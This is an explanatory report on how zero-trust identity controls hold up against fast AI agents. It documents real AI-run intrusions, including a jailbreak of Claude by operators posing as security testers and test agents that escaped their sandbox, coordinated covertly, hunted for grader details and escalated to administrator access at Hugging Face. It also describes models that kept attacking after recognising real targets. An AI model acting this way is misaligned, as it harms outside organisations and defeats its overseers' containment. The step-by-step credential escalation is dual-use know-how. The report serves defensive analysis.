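# Zero-trust identity systems facing machine-speed non-human actors

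## What is a zero-trust identity system?

A zero-trust identity system decides, one request at a time, who or what may use an organisation's files, databases and programs. It does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the office network. Every request must include evidence of identity, and the system considers that evidence, the condition of the device and the organisation's policy before granting access. US government agencies, companies and universities have moved towards this design over the past two decades, largely because their staff, data and software are no longer within one network boundary.

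Many parts of the zero-trust design developed with human users and attackers in mind. Employees sign in a few times a day, and a thief with a stolen password gets tired and works on one thing at a time. Software can now act as either the employee or the thief. A machine-speed actor is software that chooses and carries out its own actions far faster than a person. It needs no rest and can run in many copies. How well zero trust copes with such actors depends on which of its checks work only when the actor is a person moving at human speed.

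### From trusted networks to checked requests

Under the older approach, an organisation protected the edge of its network with firewalls, checked people as they came in, and gave them broad access to whatever lay inside. An attacker who got past the edge could then move from the first compromised system to others. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) name this lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges US federal agencies faced under that model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the guide, which has since become the standard reference on the subject.

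They compare the perimeter to an airport. Everyone passes through one security checkpoint, and the airport then trusts all passengers, staff and aircrew in the terminal, which is an "implicit trust zone". Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects, as if each gate had its own checkpoint.

The idea of zero trust is older than the name. The US Department of Defense's "black core" strategy shifted attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against relying on perimeters. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

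Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection. All communication must be secured wherever it travels, so a request from a desk at headquarters must meet the same requirements as one from a café. The organisation grants access for one session at a time, with least privilege (only the permissions the task needs), and access to one resource does not carry over to the next. Access decisions follow a dynamic policy, which can use the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time of day and past behaviour. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices. It authenticates and authorises requesters before granting access and continues to do so while access lasts. Finally, it collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

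These are ideals, and the guide allows compromises. For example, "per-session" trust may mean that the system checked the requester "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues also expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside an old perimeter for an indefinite period, so attackers can still target the systems that rely on that perimeter.

A zero-trust identity system controls access through two components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource, opens or blocks the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by issuing session credentials and instructing the enforcement point. This arrangement concentrates risk as well as control, because anyone who can alter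 the engine's rules can grant access that should be denied.

### One request, from sign-in to session

Suppose a human resources officer wants to open the employee database from a company laptop.

She first signs in to an identity provider, the service that keeps the organisation's accounts and confirms who their holders are. This step is authentication, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as proving possession and control of the authenticators that belong to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Multifactor authentication requires two different kinds of proof, commonly a password plus something she carries.

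The database leaves sign-in to a separate identity provider through federation, an arrangement in which one system accepts signed statements about identity from another. The provider writes a short statement that the officer has authenticated and signs it with its signing key, a secret number. The database's software checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them. Altering the statement makes this check fail, but someone who steals the signing key can produce valid statements about anyone.

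The system next checks the laptop. The organisation has already registered it as a known device, a step called device enrollment, and given it its own credential. Rose and colleagues insist on credentials that the organisation issues, because an attacker can fake the hardware address that a machine announces on a network. A monitoring system also reports whether the laptop's operating system has the latest fixes, whether unapproved software is present, and whether any known flaws remain open.

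Software on the laptop passes the request to the policy administrator, which hands it to the policy engine. The engine then decides whether this identity may do what it has asked to do, a step called authorization. It bases the decision on the request, the records of accounts and devices, the database's minimum requirements, and outside intelligence about current attacks. Some engines apply a checklist and refuse the request if any item fails. Others compute a score, and a middling score might let the officer read a file but not change it.

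If the answer is yes, the policy administrator creates an access token, which a service accepts as proof of permission, usually for a limited time. The administrator then sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A sender-constrained token also requires the client to prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key.

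In NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the system assesses risk throughout the session, both to grant access and to maintain it. It can ask the officer to authenticate again, or close the connection, after a time limit, a request for a new resource or unusual behaviour. In an emergency, it can revoke a credential, session or device, which means cancelling it before it expires.

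Detecting "odd behaviour" requires a baseline, and the guide's baseline is a person's working day. Rose and colleagues imagine an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An engine that takes past requests into account may raise an alert if the count suddenly passes 100, or if requests arrive after office hours. An engine that evaluates each request in isolation would miss both, because every request falls within the employee's role.

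### The same request from a program

A payroll program that reads the same database every night has a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that software uses. One common form is the service account, which lets one application reach another. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, says in its body of knowledge that passwords typically protect these accounts.

A program that signs in with a stored secret has no second step, because it has no phone to receive a prompt and no finger to put on a sensor. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* that multifactor authentication is very different for a machine than for a person. Rose and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that security administration software might need only an API key (a long password for programs) where a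 human administrator would need multifactor authentication. They called the question of how such software should authenticate "an open issue".

The later checks are also weaker for the payroll program. The organisation can inspect the server that runs it, but unless the policy ties the program's secret to that server, a copy of the secret works from any other machine. Asking the program to authenticate again only makes it resend the same secret. In NIST's definition, reauthentication confirms a user's "continued presence and intent", and a scheduled job has neither in the relevant sense. Working at three in the morning and reading every record in the table are normal for the program, so the alarms that protect the HR officer's account would go off every night until somebody made them less sensitive.

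Encryption, permissions and logs still work when the actor is software rather than a person. Behavioural checks still work in part. They may even work better for a simple program than for a person, because a job that makes the same calls in the same order every night has a very regular baseline, whereas an AI agent that picks its own steps does not.

Engineers can do much better than a stored password. In a 2023 companion guide for software made up of many small services that call one another, NIST recommends five measures at run time. Services encrypt every connection. Each proves its identity with a short-lived cryptographic credential, and each has permission to call only certain others. The system also authenticates the end user at the start of the chain and confirms that this user may act on the requested resource. Checking a service's identity on every request, as the zero-trust slogan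 implies, would slow applications too much, so the guide instead recommends checking it when a connection opens and keeping connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes.

The two checks on the end user assume, as the guide states, that "all application requests are triggered by user actions". The payroll program runs on a timer, so its chain does not start with a user and there is no one to check.

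NIST's rules on the strength of sign-ins have the same limit. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) use "person" for natural persons only, and do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to programming interfaces on a user's behalf. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2017 edition took the current title partly so that later editions could cover devices and machines, but the 2025 edition did not add them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) have since asked, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how zero-trust principles could apply to AI agents.

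### How many identities belong to software

Non-human identities greatly outnumber human ones, though estimates of the ratio vary widely. The most prominent recent figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of 2,930 security leaders, which reports 109 machine identities for every human one. The software vendor ManageEngine, in findings carried by CIO Influence, puts the ratio commonly above 100 to 1 and close to 500 to 1 in some sectors. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026) cites 80 to 1 from the consultancy KPMG and 25 to 50 times from speakers at an industry conference. It calls the numbers "fuzzy" and notes that the people who supply them often sell products meant to solve the problem.

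That scepticism seems right about precision. The highest estimate is twenty times the lowest, and the figures come largely from surveys of managers, who may not know the answer. ManageEngine found that 80% of top leaders believed their organisations tracked dormant machine accounts, but barely half of the practitioners who do the work agreed. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that respondents to the Palo Alto survey expected human identities to grow by 56% within a year, which no ordinary employer's hiring plan would produce. Either "identity" there means accounts rather than people, or the answers are imprecise.

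The direction is much clearer. Even the lowest estimate is more than twenty software identities for each human one, and ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 76% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, saw growth in non-human identities. So most identities in a typical organisation get the thinner set of checks that the payroll program gets.

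### Intruders and authorised agents

Most of those identities belong to software that repeats fixed instructions, but machine-speed actors choose what to do next and can cause harm from two different positions.

An intruder has no authority in the systems it enters. It gets in through a flaw or with a stolen credential, as when AI agents used stolen credentials to take control of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better authentication keeps some intruders out by making credentials harder to steal, or useless on any machine except the one they belong to.

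An authorised agent holds permissions that somebody granted on purpose. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes AI agents as systems that act towards a goal based on decisions a model makes as it runs. An employee might let one read her email and book her travel. Granting limited authority in this way is called delegation. It requires proof that the agent is the software it claims to be, and separate proof that the employee meant to grant these permissions.

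Such an agent can exceed its task, for instance by using one of its permissions to do something nobody asked for. An outsider can also trick it. Before today's agents existed, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might induce it to do something the attacker has no right to do. In both cases authentication correctly succeeds, because the agent is who it claims to be. Only limits on its permissions and monitoring of its behaviour can contain the damage.

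Which of the two positions an agent occupies depends on whose systems it is using. An agent that one company runs properly becomes an intruder when it enters another company's network. The difference is also hard to see in logs. South warns that agents often act under their users' own identities and can't be distinguished from them, so a log may show the same employee's name whether the action was taken by her, her agent, or a thief using her token.

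### What a control's strength rests on

One way to find the controls in a zero-trust system that depend on human limits is to imagine each one facing many copies of fast, tireless software instead of the person it was built for. If a control would still protect the system equally well, it doesn't depend on those limits.

Cryptography mostly still works against attackers that act at machine speed. Without the signing key, software that makes a thousand times as many attempts as a person is still very unlikely to forge a valid signature, provided the mathematics is sound and the key isn't stolen. Access policy also works, but only against the actions it forbids. If an account has no permission to open the payroll table, its ten-thousandth request fails just as the first did. However, Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with an HR employee's credentials and laptop may still read the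 employee database. Secrecy is less reliable. A key that nobody else has seen is as safe from software as from people, but software can search many files for a carelessly stored key in the time a person takes to read a few.

The HR alarm works less well. An alert at 100 records a day relies on somebody reading it before many more records are taken, which is a fair assumption when a person is leafing through files but a doubtful one when a program can copy the whole table in one burst. A program could also use fifty stolen accounts to take 90 records a day through each, collecting 4,500 records a day without triggering the alert. Human approval is similarly limited by people's attention. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex.

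Many controls combine these foundations, so each part needs its own test. For example, the credential that opens a short connection between services rests on cryptography, and sending requests faster does not help an attacker forge it. But the connection's thirty-minute time limit is less effective against a fast program. A person typing at a keyboard can do only a modest amount in that time, while a program that has taken over a live connection and sends one request a second can make 1,800 requests before the system checks identity again.

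## How fast and how independent have AI-run intrusions been?

The public record of AI-run intrusions is small and goes back only to late 2025. In some cases, attackers used AI agents against their victims. In others, models that AI companies were training or testing got into other people's systems without anyone intending it. Software did most of the work in both groups. But people made the main decisions in the hostile intrusions where accounts show who made them, and the agents weren't always faster than ordinary criminals.

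### Attackers working through agents

The first detailed account of AI-run intrusions, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes a spying operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

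To get around Claude's training against harmful work, the operators claimed to be employees of security firms running defensive tests, and their software split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Copies of Claude then surveyed the targets, found flaws, collected passwords and certificates, tested which systems each credential opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy.

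Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked inside a database for two to six hours, and the operator for five to 20 minutes. These figures measure effort rather than control, since the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack.

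The percentages are also hard to check. Anthropic inferred them from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, with activity peaking at several operations per second. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it didn't name the victims. Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. Any checking they did outside Claude would be missing from Anthropic's estimate.

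Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, investigated a ransomware attack with a similar division of labour. According to its report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026), a human attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while specialised agents carried them out and re-planned as they went. The agents got in through a public programming interface and searched the company's code for passwords and tokens that developers had left there. Some of those tokens opened the system that stored secrets for the company's programs, including master administrative credentials. The attacker also stole cloud keys and used them to run the victim's own AI services in support of the attack. The attacker then tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but the rules on who could change those files blocked the attempt.

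The intrusion took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks for one of this scale. The agents were more than 33 times as fast if two weeks means 336 hours of continuous work, but only about eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Much of their advantage may come from being able to work around the clock.

Some of the evidence for AI's role in this case comes from what the attacker said during ransom negotiations, when they had good reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found supporting traces, including parallel calls to several AI models and structured notes used to pass information between agents. However, Unit 42 sells a service for defending against AI-driven attacks and promotes it in the same article.

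*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack that began with working credentials left in publicly readable cloud storage. The stolen account was not an administrator's, but it could alter a program that ran with an administrator's rights, and eight minutes later the intruder had administrator access. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, inferred the use of AI from what the intruder did, without a confession or an AI company's logs.

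The intruder in that case also tried to enter cloud accounts whose numbers were digits in ascending or descending order, and one script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark take these as signs of a language model inventing details. They call the attack "AI-assisted", which seems right because the record doesn't show how much of it a person directed.

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) presents stronger evidence for an agent, in an intrusion on May 10, 2026. The intruder exploited a known flaw in an internet-facing programming tool and found two cloud credentials on the machine. It used them to fetch a remote-login key from the victim's store of secrets, then used the key to open eight sessions on a second machine, and copied an internal database.

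Clark argues that a language model chose these later steps as it went. The intruder guessed at what the database contained, and one guess didn't fit the software the others resembled. It took a password from the output of one step and used it in the next. Its commands included a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", and it formatted its output for another program to read. Clark concedes that a well-written script might show any one of the formatting signs, and that speed alone doesn't distinguish an agent from a script. The argument depends on finding all these signs together.

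Together, the signs are good evidence that an agent ran the second half of the intrusion, but they don't show who picked the victim or whether a person was watching. Alger (2026), in *Security* magazine, described the attack as "driven entirely by AI", which is more than Clark's evidence supports.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The strongest evidence that AI models have acted independently in intrusions comes from AI companies' own accidents, because a company that runs a model can read the full record of its actions.

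In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In each test, Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

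In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it carried on each time.

Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages. The package sent back that company's credentials, which Claude used to get into more of its systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded the target was real and stopped.

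No person approved any of these steps, so the models acted more independently than GTG-1002's agents did. They had still been told to attack something, and they ran without the monitoring Anthropic applies to its public models. Six runs out of 141,006 isn't a success rate, since most runs presumably never left the simulation. Anthropic gives no times for the intrusions. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions.

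OpenAI's Medicare incident began with a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19.

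The agent used no stolen credential. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) says that the agent bypassed access controls, which is compatible with OpenAI's account because the agent went around the sign-in check. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

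Accounts differ on whether the attempt on the health institute came before or after the Medicare breach. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises *New York Times* reporting and dates the breach to June 18, which is the same moment in American time, but the attempt to June 20–21. If Information Age is right that the attempt came first, the agent met a refusal at one agency and went looking for a weaker one. Hensley also lists apparently unsuccessful attempts in May on a University of New Mexico digital library and on Data USA, a public data repository. All of these came out of routine data gathering.

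Many more such incidents have occurred than the named ones. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks later by searching its own logs. Nobody can do the same for agents that criminals run on their own machines, so hostile cases are probably more under-reported than accidental ones.

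### Comparison with human-run intrusions

Security companies publish figures on how quickly intruders move, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

CrowdStrike, a security company, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to its first move to another machine. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives the time between one group gaining access and a second group taking it over. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That reflects how well criminals have organised their trade with one another rather than how fast anyone moves through a network.

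*Fight back faster* (2026) cites Unit 42's annual report as finding that intruders can go from first access to data theft in as little as 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before. BriefGlance's *AI-Driven Attacks Accelerate 4x, Exploiting Identity Weaknesses and Complexity* presents the same number as the speed of AI-driven attacks. The number comes from a study of about 750 major incidents of all kinds, so it can't show how fast AI-driven attacks are.

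| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, criminal groups in 2025 | First access | Move to another machine | 29 minutes on average |
| Unit 42's annual report, in *Fight back faster* | First access | Data theft | As little as 72 minutes |
| Brucato and Clark, November 2025 | Credential theft | Administrator access | 8 minutes |
| Clark, May 2026 | First connection | Last database copy | 69 minutes |
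| Unit 42, ransomware case | Start of the intrusion | End of the intrusion | Under 10 hours |

On these figures, the agents were not clearly faster than people. Clark says the May intrusion took "under one hour", but the article's timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes. The intruder reached its second machine about 67 minutes after getting in, more than twice the average time CrowdStrike reports for criminal groups.

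However, most of that time was a pause. The first session ended 48 minutes before anyone used the stolen cloud credentials, and Clark suggests the attacker was moving them from one set of tools to another. Once the credentials were in use, the attacker needed four minutes to reach the second machine and less than two more to copy the database. A person may have caused the delay, in which case a more fully automated attack would skip it. The breakout figures aren't purely human either, because the quickest criminals must already rely on scripts to break into a network and spread in 27 seconds.

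Agents therefore seem to add speed in work that scripts handle badly. When a network differs from what a script's author expected, an agent can keep working at a pace similar to that of a script on a network it was written for.

### Speed, persistence, parallelism and cost

"Machine speed" is often used for several different advantages, and each one weakens a different kind of control.

Speed weakens any control that takes effect only after a delay, such as the half-hour limit on connections between services. The eight sessions in the May intrusion took 113 seconds in total, so the intruder would have finished long before such a limit ran out.

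Controls that work by being tedious are weaker against an attacker that keeps trying after it fails. Mythos 5 needed an account at the software registry to publish its package, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. According to Anthropic, the model looked for a free phone number service, failed, tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, failed again, and finally found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Requiring a phone number is a rough test of whether a person is behind an account, and here it delayed the model but didn't stop it. Many people would have given up, or at least questioned whether this was still part of the exercise.

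Parallelism defeats controls that count events per account or per address. In the May intrusion, 12 requests to the victim's cloud account arrived from 11 internet addresses within 22 seconds, so an alarm for many requests from a single address would not have gone off. Using many identities at once has a similar effect. Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the November case, but this includes 14 sessions under six shared roles. Counting each role once gives 11 roles and user accounts. Even 11 make cleanup difficult, because an intruder who keeps any one of them keeps some access. The agents in the ransomware case likewise set up several overlapping ways back in, including login keys and cloud identities.

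Cheap attempts are a problem for organisations that count on not being worth the trouble to attack. Clark argues that a conventional attacker must pay for engineering time to write a new script for each new kind of target, while an attacker with an agent pays only for computing. The research model in Anthropic's tests scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. The ransomware attacker may have paid even less than usual for computing, since part of the bill went to the victim whose AI services it had taken over.

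Cost has the least evidence of the four. Neither Clark nor Unit 42 estimates what an intrusion costs. Errors raise the cost because an attacker has to check that the AI's results are real before relying on them, and because attempts to log in to accounts that don't exist may attract attention.

### Where credentials mattered

Most of these attackers did not get in through identity systems. The May intrusion, the ransomware attack and the Medicare breach all began with a weakness in software exposed to the internet. This fits the wider pattern in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which lists exploited vulnerabilities as the most common entry route, at 31%. The clearest exception among the hostile cases is the November intrusion, which started with a stolen credential. Weak passwords also played a part in Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

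According to BriefGlance, Unit 42 found that 89% of breaches exploited identity weaknesses. This figure covers weaknesses exploited at any stage of a breach, while Verizon's covers only how the intruder got in, so the two need not conflict. An intruder who enters through a software flaw and then uses a stolen password would count toward both. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells identity security products, so it has an interest in defining identity weaknesses broadly.

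In the hostile cases, credentials mattered most after entry. GTG-1002's agents took certificates from configuration files, the ransomware attacker's agents took tokens from source code, and the May intruder took cloud keys from the machine it had broken into. Anyone who found these stored secrets could use them. None of the accounts describes an agent forging a signature or breaking encryption, and the agents had little reason to try while they could read usable credentials in files.

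## How did AI agents turn stolen credentials into control of Hugging Face's systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to several of its internal clusters (groups of machines that run programs together). They got in through software flaws, then gained further access mainly by finding credentials and using them as the rightful holder would.

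This intrusion is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a technical timeline from the victim's side. OpenAI later published a technical report on what its agents had done. Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also read the agents' messages and transcripts.

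### A test that reached the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability. The intrusion involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, ran with reduced safeguards. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion.

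OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal store. From July 8 they exploited flaws in that store to reach the public internet. They also used the store to exchange messages.

The message board let hundreds of agents work together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent posted a credential it had found, the credential became available to all the others on the board.

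These numbers are estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI also set the period they could study. But OpenAI did not pay them, and no other outsiders have published an analysis of comparable records.

The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material from the test. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions, according to the summary of its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they had already worked out how to generate the expected answers. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts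 and reject any answer reached in the wrong way, so they looked for clues about how the grader worked. This explanation is more credible because it rests on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got their answers.

### From leaked tokens to a production worker

On July 10, an agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. According to OpenAI, the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the tokens on the message board.

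The tokens carried the rights of ordinary users, who can upload a dataset but can't enter the company's internal systems. Agents also tried to create accounts that day, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of them succeed. Being unable to sign up made little difference, because another user's leaked token worked just as well.

Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in the upload-processing software and made the server disclose its own files. A second flaw later let agents run code on the server. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for the site.

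Even the first flaw exposed credentials, because anyone who could read the worker's settings could see the cloud keys and database password kept there. Delinea, a company that sells identity security products, calls this flaw more instructive than the one that allowed code to run. Its *Every credential was a read* (2026) argues that a flaw that lets an intruder read files is at least as dangerous as the credentials stored within its reach. Delinea thinks few organisations have counted how many credentials such a flaw could expose.

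### Half a day from worker to administrator

The table traces the credentials through July 11. Its times come from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported by Delinea and by Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What the agents used | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The worker's own token | Contact with the software that manages the cluster |
| 15:51 | A token with write access | A dataset repository for passing data out |
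| 17:33 | Temporary cloud credentials | A list of networks and clusters, requested from outside addresses |
| 19:53 | Permission to start new programs | Full control of machines in the cluster, 11 in all |
| 19:59 | A database password from the worker's settings | An internal database |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | Control of the machines, and 24-hour tokens | Stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
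| 21:23 | An enrollment key | A place on the company's private network |
| 22:43 | A shared broker credential | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second |

The events in the first and last rows are 12 hours and 33 minutes apart, which fits OpenAI's statement that the agents went from running code on one worker to administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues say the agents first ran code in the afternoon, but the timeline shows agents contacting the cluster's management software from a worker at 10:10. If the later time is right, the period OpenAI describes may extend into the early morning of July 12, when agents were starting programs in other clusters.

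Hugging Face ran its workers on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. The first credential in the table is a token that Kubernetes gives each program by default so the program can identify itself. An intruder who can run code inside the program can use the token as well.

The agents then obtained a more powerful identity. The cloud provider offers each machine temporary credentials through an internal service, and Hugging Face had not blocked the workers from contacting it. An agent inside a worker could therefore get the whole machine's credentials. It used them to identify itself to the cluster as the machine and request new tokens belonging to a storage component. The cluster issued the tokens, which were valid for 24 hours.

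The storage component had far more permission than its job seems to require. It could start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped those programs from taking control of the machines they ran on. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that the agents immediately used this permission to take over a machine. They then set up self-restarting programs on 11 machines, so deleting the programs would not have been enough to remove the intruder.

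### The 136 keys and the shared broker credential

Control of the machines let the agents read the secrets stored in the cluster. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in secret objects, where programs can retrieve them. One production secret object at Hugging Face held 136 keys, and the company wrote that everything that followed on that day and the next "descends from it".

Storing many keys together defeats least privilege. If permission to read the stored object covers all 136 keys in it, a program that needs one key can also read the other 135. Delinea calls this an aggregation problem. In this case, the agents could get all the keys from one place without knowing in advance which would be useful.

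Two of the keys mattered most. The agents used one, a reusable enrollment key for the company's private network, to register 181 devices, according to Tailscale (2026), which makes the network software. The other was the credential for an access broker, an internal service that let users and programs reach many clusters.

Such a broker lets its users reach many clusters without a separate credential for each, but the broker itself must be able to enter all of them. Hugging Face had given it a single credential shared across the clusters and put that identity in a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. "We had wrongly provisioned that broker," the company wrote. Separate credentials with narrower rights would have forced the agents to find a new way into each cluster. The shared credential also made it harder to tell from the logs which cluster had used it.

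OpenAI reports that an agent used the broker credential to list about 54 destinations. It says the agent then read an inventory of a cluster, using rights equivalent to an administrator's. Hugging Face reports that an agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within a second, and it found traces of the same access on most of the clusters that shared the credential. The accounts are probably compatible, since Hugging Face describes what the credential allowed and OpenAI describes one use of it. OpenAI also confirms that agents started programs in two other clusters early on July 12, so they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as look at them.

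The important keys may not all have come from that one object. OpenAI says an agent used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the broker shortly before midnight, more than an hour after the time in Hugging Face's timeline. The secret may have been a second copy of the credential, or the two companies may be describing the same event differently.

### Why sign-in checks rarely got in the way

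Authentication doesn't check how a requester got a credential. The agents presented real tokens, keys and passwords, so they passed authentication. Multifactor authentication could not protect credentials that belonged to programs, because no person is present to supply a second factor when a program logs in. Some of the credentials also worked from machines outside Hugging Face's network, because nothing tied them to the machines they were meant for.

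Delinea lists twelve steps in the intrusion and labels four of them "read". In four more, the agents used a credential to enter another system. In two they obtained new tokens, in one they made the malicious upload, and in one they ran code on a worker. Delinea's summary oversimplifies this list by counting ten steps as "reads" of credentials and two as tokens that the agents obtained with something they had already read. The list also has no separate step for the program that took control of a machine, although the agents needed that control to reach the 136 keys in the way Hugging Face describes.

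Hugging Face gives the software flaws more weight in its own summary. It says the first flaw gave the agents the worker's secrets and the second gave them a foothold inside the perimeter, after which they followed a standard pattern of escalation. Excessive permissions were also a major factor. A stolen token for the storage component would have been far less useful if that component had not been able to start programs across the cluster. trackr.live's title, which pairs valid credentials with overbroad grants, is therefore a better short description than Delinea's.

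Delinea's broader claim, that no step required the agents to defeat an authentication control, holds up much better, since nothing in the public accounts contradicts it for Hugging Face's systems. Even the tokens the agents forged there had valid signatures, because the agents had stolen the signing key.

The claim does not extend to OpenAI's own network, where an authentication check failed. In late June, before the intrusion, agents in an ExploitGym test sent OpenAI's package store a forged administrator token with an invalid signature. The store should have rejected it, but returned a valid token.

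Delinea has a commercial reason to blame identity failures, since it sells products that replace stored credentials with temporary ones. But its evidence comes mostly from mistakes that Hugging Face admitted against its own interest. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reaches much the same view, naming the shared broker credential, the readable signing key and the enrollment key as the weaknesses that turned a compromise into a serious incident.

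### What the agents took

The agents did little harm to customers given how much access they had. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. They read an internal database but did not change it, and network logs showed no bulk copying from it. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had checked that its published software was clean.

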